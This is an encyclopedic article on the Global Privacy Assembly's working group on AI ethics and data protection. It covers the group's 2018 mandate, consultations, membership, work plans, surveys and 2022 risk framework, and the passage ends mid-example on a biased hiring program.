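# The Global Privacy Assembly's Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence

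## The 2018 declaration and the mandate it gave the Group

The Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence (the Group) is a permanent committee of the Global Privacy Assembly (the Assembly), the worldwide association of data protection authorities. The authorities created it in Brussels on 23 October 2018, in the declaration where they also endorsed six principles for artificial intelligence.

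A data protection authority is a public body, usually independent of government, that supervises how organisations handle personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a home address or a medical scan. Examples include France's Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL) and the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office. People who think a company has misused their data can complain to an authority, and many authorities can investigate, order changes and impose fines. AI concerns them because developers often train AI systems on personal data, and because organisations use the finished systems to sort, score and judge people.

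Until 2019 the Assembly was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC). Under the ICDPPC's *Rules and Procedures* (2018), an authority can join if it is a public entity with a legal basis, supervises data protection or privacy law as one of its main tasks, works under legislation compatible with the main international instruments, and has adequate powers and independence. The Assembly now has more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025).

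### How the Assembly adopts a text

The Assembly holds an annual closed session for members and observers (bodies, such as the Council of Europe, that take part without being members). An authority or working group that wants the Assembly to take a common position must submit a draft at least eight weeks ahead, with at least four other authorities as co-sponsors. The session decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Each country has one vote however many authorities it sends, so Canada's federal privacy commissioner and Quebec's commission, which both co-sponsored the 2018 text, shared a single vote. A member that disagrees can ask the session to record its dissent in the adopted text. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) keep all these provisions.

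The Assembly has no legal status, and its resolutions are not law. Its rules describe a good resolution as enduring guidance or a contribution to public debate. After adoption, the sponsor names a contact person for a year, and members "are encouraged" to report what they have done in response in their own jurisdictions, but they face no penalty for doing nothing. A resolution's force comes from the members, who can draw on it when they apply their national laws. Linkomies, in *Global privacy commissioners adopt resolutions on AI*, judged that the Assembly's large and mixed membership limits agreement on controversial matters but that the resolutions still "bear much weight".

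The 2018 session brought together 236 delegates from 76 countries, according to an ICDPPC press release (2018). It is unclear how they voted on AI, since the ICDPPC's official summary of decisions (2018) uses the word "adopted" but gives no vote count.

### The authors and the six principles

Three European authorities wrote the ICDPPC's 2018 *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (the Declaration): the CNIL, the Italian Garante, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the European Union's own institutions. Fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it, far more than the rules require, but none was African. Eight were European (Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Norway, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), four came from the Americas (Argentina, Canada, Mexico and Quebec) and two from Asia (Hong Kong and the Philippines).

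The members had first discussed AI two years earlier, in Marrakesh. By 2018 they were worried about the opacity of deep learning, biased training data, the concentration of the AI market among a few companies, and the use of AI for mass surveillance. They also wrote that they needed "to think about human rights more broadly" than privacy alone, which is relevant to the disputes that followed.

The first principle is fairness and respect for human rights. Organisations should use data only in ways compatible with the purpose they collected it for. A hospital that takes X-rays to treat its patients, for example, should not pass them to an insurer that wants to train a pricing model. Organisations should also consider how a system affects groups and society as well as individuals. The authorities added that certain uses of AI need boundaries, without naming any.

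The second principle is continued vigilance and accountability through audits, monitoring and impact assessments, with responsibility shared by everyone in the chain of suppliers and users. For example, if a city buys software that flags suspected benefit fraud, both the city and the vendor should keep checking whom it flags after launch.

The third principle, transparency and intelligibility, calls for different information for different audiences. A person who chats with a bank's automated assistant should know that it is a machine, while an auditor needs access to much more. The authorities also called for investment in research on explainable AI, a request aimed more at governments and laboratories than at the bank.

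Under the fourth principle, "ethics by design", developers should build in privacy protection from the start of a project and document the likely effects on people, both then and as the project develops. The maker of a camera that counts shoppers would have to ask early on whether the camera needs to record faces.

The fifth principle is the empowerment of individuals, who should be able to see their data, object to its use and have it erased where the law provides for this. It also covers decisions that a computer system makes about a person, wholly or partly by itself. Where the law gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with significant effects, the authorities wanted to guarantee that right. Elsewhere, people should at least be able to challenge the decision. If a program rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant could insist on a human decision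 in one country but only dispute the program's decision in another.

The last principle is to reduce unlawful bias and discrimination through technical research, guidance, and reasonable steps to keep data accurate, current and as complete as possible. For example, an employer that trains a hiring program on its past appointments should check whether the program favors men because the employer used to favor them.

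The authorities used soft verbs throughout the declaration, such as "promoting", "fostering" and "investing in", so it would be hard to show that any particular company had breached a principle.

### The mandate

The authorities also called for common international principles for governing AI and set up the Group as their contribution to that effort. The Group was to write further guidance to accompany the six principles and to promote "understanding of and respect for" them among everyone involved in developing AI, including governments and public authorities, standardisation bodies, the designers, providers and researchers of AI systems, companies, citizens and end users. It also had to take account of the Assembly's other working groups and report regularly to the members.

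The Group is meant to reach a very wide public, but its members take part voluntarily. Its mandate includes no budget, deadline or investigative powers. The Group held its first call in January 2019, with the CNIL, the EDPS and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner as co-chairs.

### The public consultation

The authorities consulted the public after adopting the Declaration, so the comments informed the Group's work. The consultation closed on 15 February 2019. Hong Kong's commissioner wrote a draft summary of the responses, which the Group attached to the ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019).

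Eight of the 17 submissions came from business: Google, the insurers Aviva and AIG, and five industry associations. Five came from individuals and others. The Bavarian data protection commissioner, the Danish Business Authority and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank, sent one each, and eight Latin American non-governmental organisations (NGOs) sent a joint submission. Nobody from the Asia-Pacific region replied. The Hong Kong commissioner advised readers to keep the large share of business responses in mind, which was sensible because a tally of opinions in this sample would mean little. All the respondents supported the six principles in general terms but disagreed about what the principles should mean in practice.

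Transparency drew the most comment. CIPL argued that it is practically impossible to explain why some complex algorithms arrive at a specific result, and that human review, redress and feedback tools would help people more. Google objected that only experts would understand published source code, and that publishing it would allow malicious use and put intellectual property at risk. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, also thought that disclosing code would not help, and Aviva wanted protection for commercially sensitive information. The Latin American NGOs, by contrast, thought it unfair to make individuals responsible for understanding such complex systems, and wanted organisations to respect people's rights whether or not those people had clicked to consent.

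Some of this was a misunderstanding, because the authorities had called for "algorithmic transparency" without defining it and several businesses took them to mean publishing code. The Group was more precise in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Risks for Rights and Freedoms of Individuals Posed by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022). It said that a person subject to an automated decision should learn at least what kind of decision it is, which personal information went into it, and the rules and main parameters behind it. Companies should not invoke trade secrets to withhold a sufficient explanation, and supervisory authorities must be able to inspect both data and models. The Group allowed narrow exceptions, such as fraud detection. This settles the Group's own position on secrecy, but it answers CIPL's point about models that nobody can explain less fully. The Group called explainability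 a "core characteristic" of AI systems but conceded that it may be particularly challenging to achieve.

A second dispute was over how much data is needed to prevent bias. CIPL wanted the authorities to make it easier to obtain and share sensitive data, such as gender, race and health, because it said developers need this data to avoid discriminatory results. The argument has some merit, since a bank that does not know which of its applicants are women will struggle to find out whether its lending model treats women worse. But data protection law is partly based on collecting no more data than necessary, and CIPL's argument could justify collecting almost anything. The Group made the question a work item and concluded in 2022 that maximising data collection is no "silver bullet" against bias. The narrower question of when an organisation may use sensitive data remained open for insurance,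 at least. The Group planned to study that use, but the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) still listed no authority to lead the work.

CIPL also wanted the authorities to welcome the reuse of data for new purposes, since some valuable uses are impossible to foresee. The Group kept the rule that organisations should use data only for the purpose they specified, but noted that some countries allow compatible further uses or make exceptions for research.

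Bitkom thought data protection authorities should not give themselves the job of assessing effects on groups and society, which it considered ambiguous and difficult to assess. The Latin American NGOs in effect answered this with an example from their region, where AI systems with biased databases help to identify the parts of a city where crime is most likely. The harm there falls on a neighbourhood, and a complaint from one resident about one record would miss most of it. The Group agreed with the NGOs on the substance. In the Global Privacy Assembly's 2022 report, it warned that inferences drawn from the behaviour of groups can reinforce stereotypes and historical injustice, and it included harm to people as members of a group among the risks to assess. However, it placed the warning about inferences under ethics rather than legal requirements. Some of its members had raised a similar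 doubt to Bitkom's in 2019, when they asked how far they could speak about inequality and the environment from the standpoint of data protection.

The fourth disagreement was about automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contains a right not to be subject to them. The European Banking Federation pointed out that lawyers disagreed about whether this prohibits such decisions or only lets people ask for a human to decide. The federation wanted the authorities to permit automated decisions and let people request a human review of the significant ones. A Danish respondent who signed as "Observer" feared that nobody challenges a system's decisions once it is in place, and wanted people to be able to have them reconsidered, and if necessary overruled, without algorithms. Another individual, Rikke Graff, wrote that the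 choice must be left to the person.

If people can refuse an automated decision, a bank needs staff to decide those cases from the start. If they can only ask for a review, the program decides every case, and staff re-examine only those whose applicants have the knowledge and patience to complain. The Group did not choose between the two in its 2022 report. It wrote that everyone should be able to contest an automated decision and obtain human intervention, and that "in some jurisdictions" people can also refuse one in principle, which left the matter roughly where the Declaration had. The Assembly has since turned to the quality of human review. The EDPS's *Global Privacy Assembly 2025* (2025) lists a resolution on meaningful human oversight among the texts adopted that year.

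### The roundtable in Tunis

On 12 June 2019 the CNIL, the EDPS and Canada's privacy commissioner met eight organisations in private at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, in Tunis. The eight included Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia and Access Now, the civil society organisation that runs RightsCon. This group was much less commercial than the respondents to the consultation, and its complaint was different. Several participants urged the authorities to enforce existing data protection law before developing new principles. One argued against using the word "governance" in any future work.

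The Group could do little about that because its mandate was to promote principles, and it does no enforcement itself. Its members handle enforcement, each under its own law.

Participants also asked for a clear definition of AI, openness about where companies and public bodies use it, and a warning that anonymisation, the removal of details that identify people, is not a sufficient remedy. None of the ten items in the Group's plan for 2019 to 2021 covers anonymisation, and in its 2022 report the Group recommended anonymised data as one way to use less personal information.

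One participant doubted that data protection authorities should deal with discrimination, since the subject extends well beyond privacy law, and wanted them to press private companies harder on data protection principles instead. But the authorities had already made bias the subject of their sixth principle, and in 2022 the Group still called for AI-assisted decisions to be checked regularly for discrimination.

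Another participant in Tunis suggested that the authorities collect all their AI-related decisions in one place. In 2019 the Group started two collections, one of policy documents and one of real-life uses of AI. In 2025 it planned a list of all the AI guidelines that data protection authorities have issued, to be updated every six months. The guidelines set out what authorities expect of companies, but they are not the decisions that the participant wanted to collect.

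## Members, chairs and the yearly work plan

The Group's three founding co-chairs, the CNIL, the EDPS and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, still held the role in July 2021. Two years later only the CNIL and the EDPS were co-chairs, and Hong Kong was an ordinary member, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's 2023 report on the Group. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had become a co-chair by October 2024, and Hong Kong was one again by July 2025, bringing the total to four. The Group did not explain in its 2023 or 2025 report why Hong Kong had stopped co-chairing or resumed.

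The EDPS has also been the Group's secretariat from the beginning. It keeps the Group's collections of documents and is the contact point for authorities that want to add to them. The Group has no budget, so the EDPS's own staff presumably do this work.

It is unclear whether the chairs have changed since July 2025. As of August 2026, the Global Privacy Assembly's online index, *Working Group Reports*, had a report from the Group for every year from 2019 to 2025 but none for 2026. The Assembly has met since then, and Guernsey's authority, a member of the Group, took part in the meeting's work on AI, deepfakes and smart glasses, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026).

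### Members and observers

In the Group's first year, 19 authorities and observers took part or expressed an interest in joining. The membership then grew quickly and stopped.

| Date of report | Co-chairs | Members, including chairs | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | CNIL, EDPS, Hong Kong | 23 | 3 |
| July 2023 | CNIL, EDPS | 40 | 7 |
| October 2024 | CNIL, EDPS, Korea | 40 | 7 |
| July 2025 | CNIL, EDPS, Hong Kong, Korea | 40 | 7 |

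The totals since 2023 include the CNIL and the EDPS, which the Group left out of its printed lists of 38 members. With those two, the Group has 40 members, a little over a quarter of the Assembly's total.

Europe had 12 of the 23 members in 2021, and Gabon had the only African one. By 2023 Europe had 15 of 40, counting Georgia and Turkey. The Americas had 13, the Asia-Pacific region seven, Africa four and the Middle East one (Israel). Europe's share had therefore fallen, but the 40 members came from fewer than 40 countries, because state, provincial and city authorities can join alongside national ones. Canada and Mexico had four members each, Germany and Australia three each, and Argentina two. Neither Brazil nor South Africa had a member.

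The list may also be out of date. The Group named the same 38 authorities in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Mexico abolished INAI, its federal data protection and transparency institute, in March 2025 and moved its data protection work to a government ministry, but the Group still listed INAI that July. In 2024, 16 members completed a questionnaire on generative AI that the Group had sent them, which is a better guide to how many are active.

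The observers in 2021 were the Council of Europe, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the International Committee of the Red Cross. By 2023, the OECD, the Qatar Financial Centre, the privacy office of the US Department of Justice, and New York City's technology office had also joined. No company or campaign group is an observer, so the Group has to arrange separate meetings or consultations to hear from them.

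### How a year's work runs

The Group is permanent, unlike most of the Assembly's working groups, which last a single year. It follows the same cycle each year. The members agree on a list of items, and at least one authority has to volunteer as rapporteur for each item, to lead or share the drafting. The rapporteurs circulate drafts, and the members discuss them on calls. The Group held three calls in both 2023 and 2024, and two in the first half of 2025. Between July and October it writes its annual report, which goes to the closed session along with any draft resolution that is ready.

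The chairs also fill in a quarterly form for the Assembly's executive committee. The form for early 2021, in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Quarterly Stocktake from the GPA's Working Groups* (2021), describes problems more openly than most of the annual reports do. The Group held a call on 29 April. Italy and Germany had written a first draft on one item, and the chairs were calling for more rapporteurs to help the two countries. The form recorded "no advance due to a lack of resources" on another item, so the Group dropped its plan to present that item in October.

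The Assembly also assigns some of the Group's work. In 2020 it asked the Group and its enforcement cooperation working group to write principles for the use of personal data in facial recognition. The EDPS and the authorities of Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Canada formed a joint team, which the enforcement group's secretariat coordinated. The team planned to do research, draft the principles, and then, in a final phase, present them for adoption and check whether industry applied them. Few items in the Group's own plans include any check on what happens after the Group finishes a text.

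### The plan for 2019 to 2021

The Group drew up its first plan in June and July 2019, and members settled it at a meeting in Tirana that autumn. The Group asked the Assembly only to comment on the plan, not to endorse it. The ICDPPC's 2019 report lists ten items with dates and rapporteurs, and later reports show what happened to them.

| Item | First due | Lead | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
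| 1. Report on the public consultation | 2019 | Hong Kong | Published by mid-2020 |
| 2. Collection of AI guidelines and principles | 2019 | EDPS | Running since 2019 |
| 3. Collection of real-life AI cases | First overview by June 2020 | EDPS | Request for cases sent in August 2020 |
| 4. Statement on ethics, human rights and data protection | Draft in 2019 | EDPS | Still in the forward plan in 2023 |
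| 5. Statement on accountability for AI systems | 2020 | Canada, Hong Kong | Draft resolution in 2020 |
| 6. Analysis of demands for more data to remove bias | 2020 | Italy | Published in 2022 as part of a wider report on risk |
| 7. Resolution on data protection and sustainable digital growth | 2020 | CNIL | Stalled in 2021, still under reflection in 2023 |
| 8. Survey of authorities' AI expertise | 2020 | CNIL, Greece | Survey carried out in spring 2021 |
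| 9. Analysis of AI's human and environmental resources | 2021 | None | Postponed |
| 10. Analysis of AI's effect on inequality | 2021 | None | Postponed |

On a call in February 2020, just before the pandemic, members assigned staff to the items. Data protection authorities then had to deal with contact-tracing apps, health data and remote schooling, and many moved staff off voluntary work. The Assembly postponed its Mexico City conference and held the closed session online.

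In the Global Privacy Assembly's 2021 report, the Group said that seven of the 11 items then in its work plan were finished or on schedule. It must have been counting from revised dates, because only the first, second and fifth items had kept to the original ones. The fourth was already late before the pandemic began. After the closed session of 2021, the Group narrowed its efforts to the sixth, seventh and eighth items and a later addition, numbered 13, which was apparently the one on AI at work.

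The pandemic explains the delays better than the division of work. Italy and Germany drafted the sixth item, and by June 2021 they were warning that their own text was "Eurocentric". The chairs asked for volunteers from other regions. Canada volunteered, but nobody from the Global South did, although the Group had named Argentina as a possible rapporteur two years before. Eight Latin American NGOs had warned in the consultation that frameworks based mainly on the experience of the Global North might not fit how people use AI in other regions.

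Later recruitment brought in more countries but did little to change this. No African or Latin American authority led an item in either the 2019–2021 or the 2024–2025 work plan. Mexico helped Canada with an item in 2024, and Kenya offered to take part in another.

The item on AI at work fared better. Members liked the idea when it was proposed in April 2021, but only Germany and the United Kingdom were willing to be co-rapporteurs. The United Kingdom took the lead, Italy joined, and by July 2023 the three had carried out a survey and the Group had a draft resolution. Three authorities were evidently enough to finish the item, though it may have helped that one of them was the large British regulator.

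### The two collections

The Group started two collections in 2019. One contains policy documents and legal instruments from authorities, legislatures and international organisations. The other covers real-life uses of AI, for which the Group suggested cases such as school admissions, predictive medicine, hiring and dismissal, political advertising, chatbots for public services, and the "testing" of AI systems in low-income countries.

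The collection of documents lasted longer than the collection of cases, and the Group was still inviting members to send material for it in 2023 and 2024. In August 2020 the Group sent members a form for describing cases, with a deadline of 15 September. Its July 2021 report still described that deadline as upcoming. By 2023 the forward plan mentioned the cases only in passing, and in 2024 and 2025 it did not mention them at all.

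Any member or observer of the Assembly can use the document collection, but the public cannot browse it. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *Compendium of GPA Working Group Report Executive Summaries and Forward Looking Plans* (2020), the Group promised to work out with the executive committee whether to publish selected material from both collections. It repeated the promise in 2021, and in 2024 it still said only that it might consult the committee about publication "if appropriate". The lack of public access is a pity, because the developers, companies and citizens whom the Group is meant to reach would have more use for a library of cases than most regulators would. The Group's 2021, 2023 and 2024 reports also don't give the number of entries, so it is hard to tell how large the collections became.

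### Outreach

The Group was most active outside the Assembly in 2020. That February, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, a policy document that preceded its proposal for the EU's AI Act. According to a Global Privacy Assembly newsletter (2020), members planned to send a collective response, and the co-chairs submitted comments later that year. The EDPS also commented separately by publishing its own opinion on the White Paper.

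The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, also invited the EDPS to join its Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The EDPS could speak there but not vote. The Council was studying whether AI needed its own treaty. A participant at the Tunis roundtable had urged the authorities to follow that work.

Both were sensible places to go while lawmakers were still shaping AI law. But they were European institutions, and the EDPS already advises the EU on data protection, so the Group probably added less there than it could have elsewhere. One exception came in 2022, when members presented the Group's work on AI risks at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy (transcript of *Open Forum #94 Privacy Risk Management in AI*, 2022).

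In 2021 and 2023, the Group reported no direct outreach during the year, though individual members had mentioned its work at public events and in talks with governments.

### The environment and inequality

The working group never found a rapporteur for the ninth and tenth items of its first plan. The ninth was to cover mining for minerals, the energy use and emissions of cloud servers, and the people who moderate content and check data. It was to lead to a resolution in 2021. The tenth was to end in a statement on how AI affects inequality within and between countries.

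The problem was partly a shortage of staff and partly some members' doubts about their standing to speak on these subjects. In 2019 members considered two ways to address those doubts, a "surgical focus" on the points closest to data protection or joint work with the regulators responsible for each field, but did neither. In 2020 the Group said it would conclude the discussion in the coming year and suggested that the Assembly might take up both subjects in a wider context than AI. In 2021 it repeated this in almost the same words and also considered adding both subjects to the sixth item. In 2023 it still named environmental developments and global inequality among the long-term challenges for its next phase of work, but neither was an item in the plan for 2024 and 2025.

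The doubt is much more convincing for the environment than for inequality. A data protection authority has no power over a data centre's electricity supply and little expertise in it. Inequality is closer to its daily work, because an authority that investigates a welfare or credit system has to look at whom the system treats worse. The authorities had also already made commitments on discrimination in the Declaration. The surgical option would have suited inequality well. For example, the working group could have written a short paper on automated welfare decisions without taking a view on the world economy.

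### The plans since 2024

By 2024 the Group considered most of its old plan complete and wrote a shorter one. The Global Privacy Assembly's 2024 report lists four items for 2024 and 2025, and the Group later added a fifth.

Canada led the first item, on what counts as meaningful human review of automated decisions, with help from Mexico and Italy. The work finished on time, and Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) on the Group's behalf. The CNIL led the second item, a report on members' work on generative AI. The Group had wanted a lead and at least five contributors for an interim version, but members lacked the resources, so the CNIL and Korea prepared it from the replies to their questionnaire. The added item, on how members were carrying out an earlier resolution on AI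 at work, went to the three authorities that had drafted that resolution.

The other two items had no lead in October 2024 and still had none in July 2025. One was to find out which members can audit AI systems, what audits they have done and what tools they use. The United Kingdom, Germany and Kenya had agreed to take part in it. The other was the study of insurers' use of sensitive data, which would also include questions to members about discrimination in pricing and might lead to a resolution. Nobody had signed up for it.

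Leading an item takes staff time away from an authority's own cases and brings it little in return. Other parts of the Assembly have also had trouble finding leaders. Its working groups on the digital economy and on data sharing both lacked a chair in March 2022, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *68th GPA Executive Committee meeting summary 17 March 2022* (2022). The insurance item may be especially hard to lead in countries where a separate regulator supervises insurers. The lack of a leader for the audit item is harder to excuse, since the Declaration calls for audits and three authorities were already willing to help.

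The Group carried both items into its next plan, which it dated both 2026–2027 and 2026–2028 in the Global Privacy Assembly's 2025 report. Hong Kong proposed a third item, a checklist for organisations writing rules on how their employees may use generative AI. It would cover the privacy points common to most countries and leave room for local differences. Hong Kong was still waiting for co-rapporteurs that July. Members were to discuss the rest of the plan at their next meeting.

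The Group also asked the Assembly's other working groups where their plans overlapped with its own, because several had started to work on AI. One of these, the digital education group, had wanted in 2020 to build a joint collection of AI cases in schools with the Group, but it recorded no progress that year. By 2025 it had set up its own task force on AI in education (Global Privacy Assembly, *DEWG Annual Report 2025*, 2025). In February 2026, the enforcement cooperation group coordinated a joint statement on AI-generated imagery that called on organisations to build in safeguards from the outset (Global Privacy Assembly, 2026). The signatories also planned to share information on their approaches, including enforcement.

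## Surveys of authorities and the 2022 risk report

The Group ran four surveys of authorities between 2020 and 2024 and contributed to a fifth, on facial recognition. It had more success getting authorities to answer questionnaires than to lead work items, which takes much more time.

| Subject | Date | Replies | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for AI | May–June 2020 | 38 | Summary in a resolution |
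| Facial recognition | April 2021 | Over 35 | Selected national cases |
| Authorities' capacity and expertise | Second quarter of 2021 | 38 | Preliminary findings |
| AI in employment | Late April to late June 2022 | No figure in the 2023 summary | Short summary |
| Generative AI | 2024 | 16 | Interim report |

### Accountability, 2020

In May and June 2020 the Group surveyed the Assembly's members about accountability, an organisation's duty to follow data protection law and to be able to show that it does. It asked how important each of 14 proposed measures was for AI developers and for organisations that use AI, and whether organisations in the member's jurisdiction were ready for them. The Group summarised the 38 replies in a note to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

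A majority rated 13 of the 14 measures important or very important. Before using a system, an organisation would assess its ethical impact and test whether it is robust and reliable. It would publish the assessment, keep records, and disclose that it uses AI. Once the system was running, people would monitor its performance, oversee its decisions, and explain those decisions or intervene on request. The other measures were whistleblowing, cooperation with investigations, liability for the organisation if a system fails, and accreditation or certification of AI systems.

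The exception was personal liability for directors and officers when a system fails, which only about half of the respondents considered important. Few members' existing rules on AI accountability covered such liability, but few covered whistleblowing, certification or the publication of impact assessments either, and most respondents considered those three important, so unfamiliarity may not explain the lower rating. This rating is probably the most informative, because an authority can easily call a measure important and most respondents did so for nearly everything. Respondents also gave developers and users much the same ratings.

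Of the 38 respondents, 26 (68%) had no laws or guidelines specific to accountability in the use of AI. The same share thought that changing the law was the most important thing governments could do, while 63% thought that data protection authorities' first priority should be engaging with the organisations that handle data. When asked what should determine how accountable an organisation should be, 84% chose the scale of the system's effects on human rights, 50% the organisation's part in designing it, and 44% its technical capability.

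The respondents were less hopeful about companies, and for most measures only a minority thought organisations were ready. The main exception was cooperation with an investigation, at 79%, which is often already a legal duty. Liability for the organisation followed at 55%, disclosing the use of AI at 53% and keeping records at 50%. With 38 respondents, the last two figures differ by one authority.

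These figures are regulators' opinions of companies. Nobody inspected a sample of firms, and authorities hear mostly from firms that ask for advice or attract complaints, so the 79% figure does not mean that 79% of companies would cooperate. The finding that 68% lacked specific rules is more reliable, because an authority should know which laws and guidelines it works with. But the 38 respondents were less than a third of the Assembly, which had over 130 members in 2022 according to a session transcript from the IGF (2022). The Group did not name the respondents in its note. Authorities interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so specific rules may have been even rarer among the rest.

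### Facial recognition and capacity, 2021

In April 2021 the joint team on facial recognition asked members what guidance they had written, what enforcement action they had taken and whom they had consulted. It also asked which uses they considered riskiest, what the main risks were, and what real examples they knew of. More than 35 authorities from many regions replied.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives no totals for the questions on risk, so readers cannot tell which uses worried members most. Instead, it describes some of the members' work. At Brussels Airport, the federal police had used four cameras to compare passengers with a wanted list. They stopped part of the trial because of high error rates, but some of the system kept running. Belgium's supervisory body for police data found that the legal basis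 was unclear and that the police had not completed documents such as risk assessments, and it ordered them to suspend the project.

The Philippine privacy commission ordered the ride-hailing company Grab to stop a trial that verified passengers from selfies. Grab had not properly assessed the risks or identified a suitable legal basis. An authority on another continent had found much the same faults in a police system. The team chose which cases to describe, so the cases give little indication of how common such faults are. Some authorities also gave advice. Japan's authority helped a study group on airport boarding, which recommended that airports ask for passengers' consent and delete their data within 24 hours.

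The CNIL and Greece's authority ran a separate survey that spring on authorities' capacity and expertise in dealing with AI. They received 38 replies, mostly from Europe, from authorities that varied in staff and budget. The vast majority thought it relevant to share more knowledge and build capacity together, as might be expected of authorities that had agreed to answer an international network's survey on capacity. The Group wanted to use the results for a "gap analysis" of what authorities lacked, but a mostly European sample was a poor basis for identifying gaps elsewhere.

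The CNIL and Greece planned to present a report with overall conclusions at the 2021 closed session. The Global Privacy Assembly's index of working group reports lists no separate report on the survey. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the index omits the Group's 2024 report on generative AI, which the Assembly published. The authorities may also have meant the results mainly for themselves. Dalbir Singh, a policy analyst at Canada's privacy commissioner, told the IGF that the survey was one of the Group's "internal activities".

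### AI at work, 2022

In April 2021, members first discussed a survey on AI at work that would cover the products employers use to monitor staff, authorities' experience with the companies involved, and how authorities had used their powers. The United Kingdom, Germany and Italy ran the survey from late April to late June 2022, by which time the goal had broadened to identifying the main policy and legal issues.

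Many authorities thought that monitoring and hiring posed the greatest risks, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They often mentioned bias, a lack of transparency or meaningful human intervention, and employers who had no valid legal basis or had not considered whether they needed AI. They disagreed more about remedies. Some proposed extensive regulation, others a ban or restrictions on certain high-risk uses, and others guidance for employers.

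The Group did not give the number of replies in its 2023 summary, so "many" could mean ten authorities or forty. The answers helped members decide what to put in a resolution, but are not evidence of how often employers use such tools or whom the tools harm. The original idea might have produced more such evidence. The three authorities presented the survey at the closed session in 2022, but the Assembly's index lists no separate report on it.

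### Generative AI, 2024

The 2024 survey went only to the Group's 40 members. The CNIL and Korea's authority asked them what they were doing about generative AI and how they were carrying out the Assembly's 2023 resolution on it. Sixteen members replied.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024) lists the respondents. Three were Canadian and two Mexican, and the others came from Argentina, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Israel, Ivory Coast, Japan, Kenya, Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay. None was in the EU, whereas the capacity survey's sample leaned towards it. The CNIL and Korea partly filled this gap by also describing the work of the CNIL, the EDPS and the United Kingdom, none of which is listed as a respondent.

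The Group concluded in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that only a few members had done specific work on generative AI. Hong Kong's guidance, for example, covered AI in general. Kenya's authority advised organisations to follow data protection principles in line with international standards, notably the Assembly's resolution. New Zealand's authority wanted agencies to consult Māori, assess privacy risks and have a person review the output before acting on it.

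A few authorities had gone further. In June 2023, Japan's authority told OpenAI to protect sensitive information better and to explain in Japanese what ChatGPT used personal data for. Korea's authority fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about €2,400) for failing to report a data breach. It later inspected six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and recommended, among other things, that they tell users when people review user input. The fine was tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, and the inspections probably mattered more.

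Some respondents also said that most complaints about AI concerned facial recognition. This is a reason for caution about the Group's priorities, since by then it had devoted a resolution and a survey to generative AI.

The Group planned a new version of the report for the Assembly's meeting in Seoul in September 2025. Two months before the meeting, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed it as forthcoming. The Assembly's index for Seoul has only the Group's annual report, and it is unclear whether the CNIL and Korea finished the new version.

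### From a question about bias to a general framework

The Group's 2022 report on risk began with a much narrower question. In the ICDPPC's *Working Group on Ethics and Data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Group planned to study the danger of collecting as much personal data as possible in the name of "eliminating" bias. CIPL had pressed the authorities on this issue in the consultation.

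By the spring of 2021 the Group had widened the study to the other risks mentioned in the Declaration, including risks to society as a whole, according to its quarterly form for the Global Privacy Assembly. As a result, the finished report covers the environment and inequality, which nobody had volunteered to study separately, in the same category of risk as job losses. It discusses the study's original question in only a few passages.

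Italy and Germany considered their 2021 draft Eurocentric, so they planned a special meeting where members could contribute without joining the drafting team. The final text is somewhat broader. The Group drew on the OECD's recommendation on AI and noted where national laws differ, for instance on reusing data for research. But the list of individual rights still follows the GDPR closely, and the five officials who presented the framework at the IGF came from Canada, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

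### How the framework works

The Group presented the framework to the Assembly in Istanbul in October 2022. The framework is voluntary and does not replace any legal duty. The Group advised organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they develop or use AI, and set out nine aspects to consider, from fairness and transparency to security and ethics. It then described a process for managing risk.

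Kristina Zenner, a German official, told the IGF about a large American company that developed software to rank job applicants. The software discriminated against women because its training data came from existing staff, who were mostly men.

The retailer and the vendor would start with the context, recording what the program is for, where its data came from and what its designers assumed. The designers may have used past appointments as a proxy for being good at the job. The setting matters too. In the Global Privacy Assembly's risk report, the Group distinguished one-off shopping recommendations from more consequential uses such as medical diagnosis. Hiring is closer to diagnosis, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job.

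Next, they would identify the risks. The Group listed ten broad categories, including unfair discrimination, lack of transparency, breaches of data protection principles, exploitation of people's weaknesses, and harm to people's access to services or opportunities. Several apply here. The program may rank women lower, rejected applicants may not know why, and the vendor may have trained it on old applications that people submitted for a different purpose.

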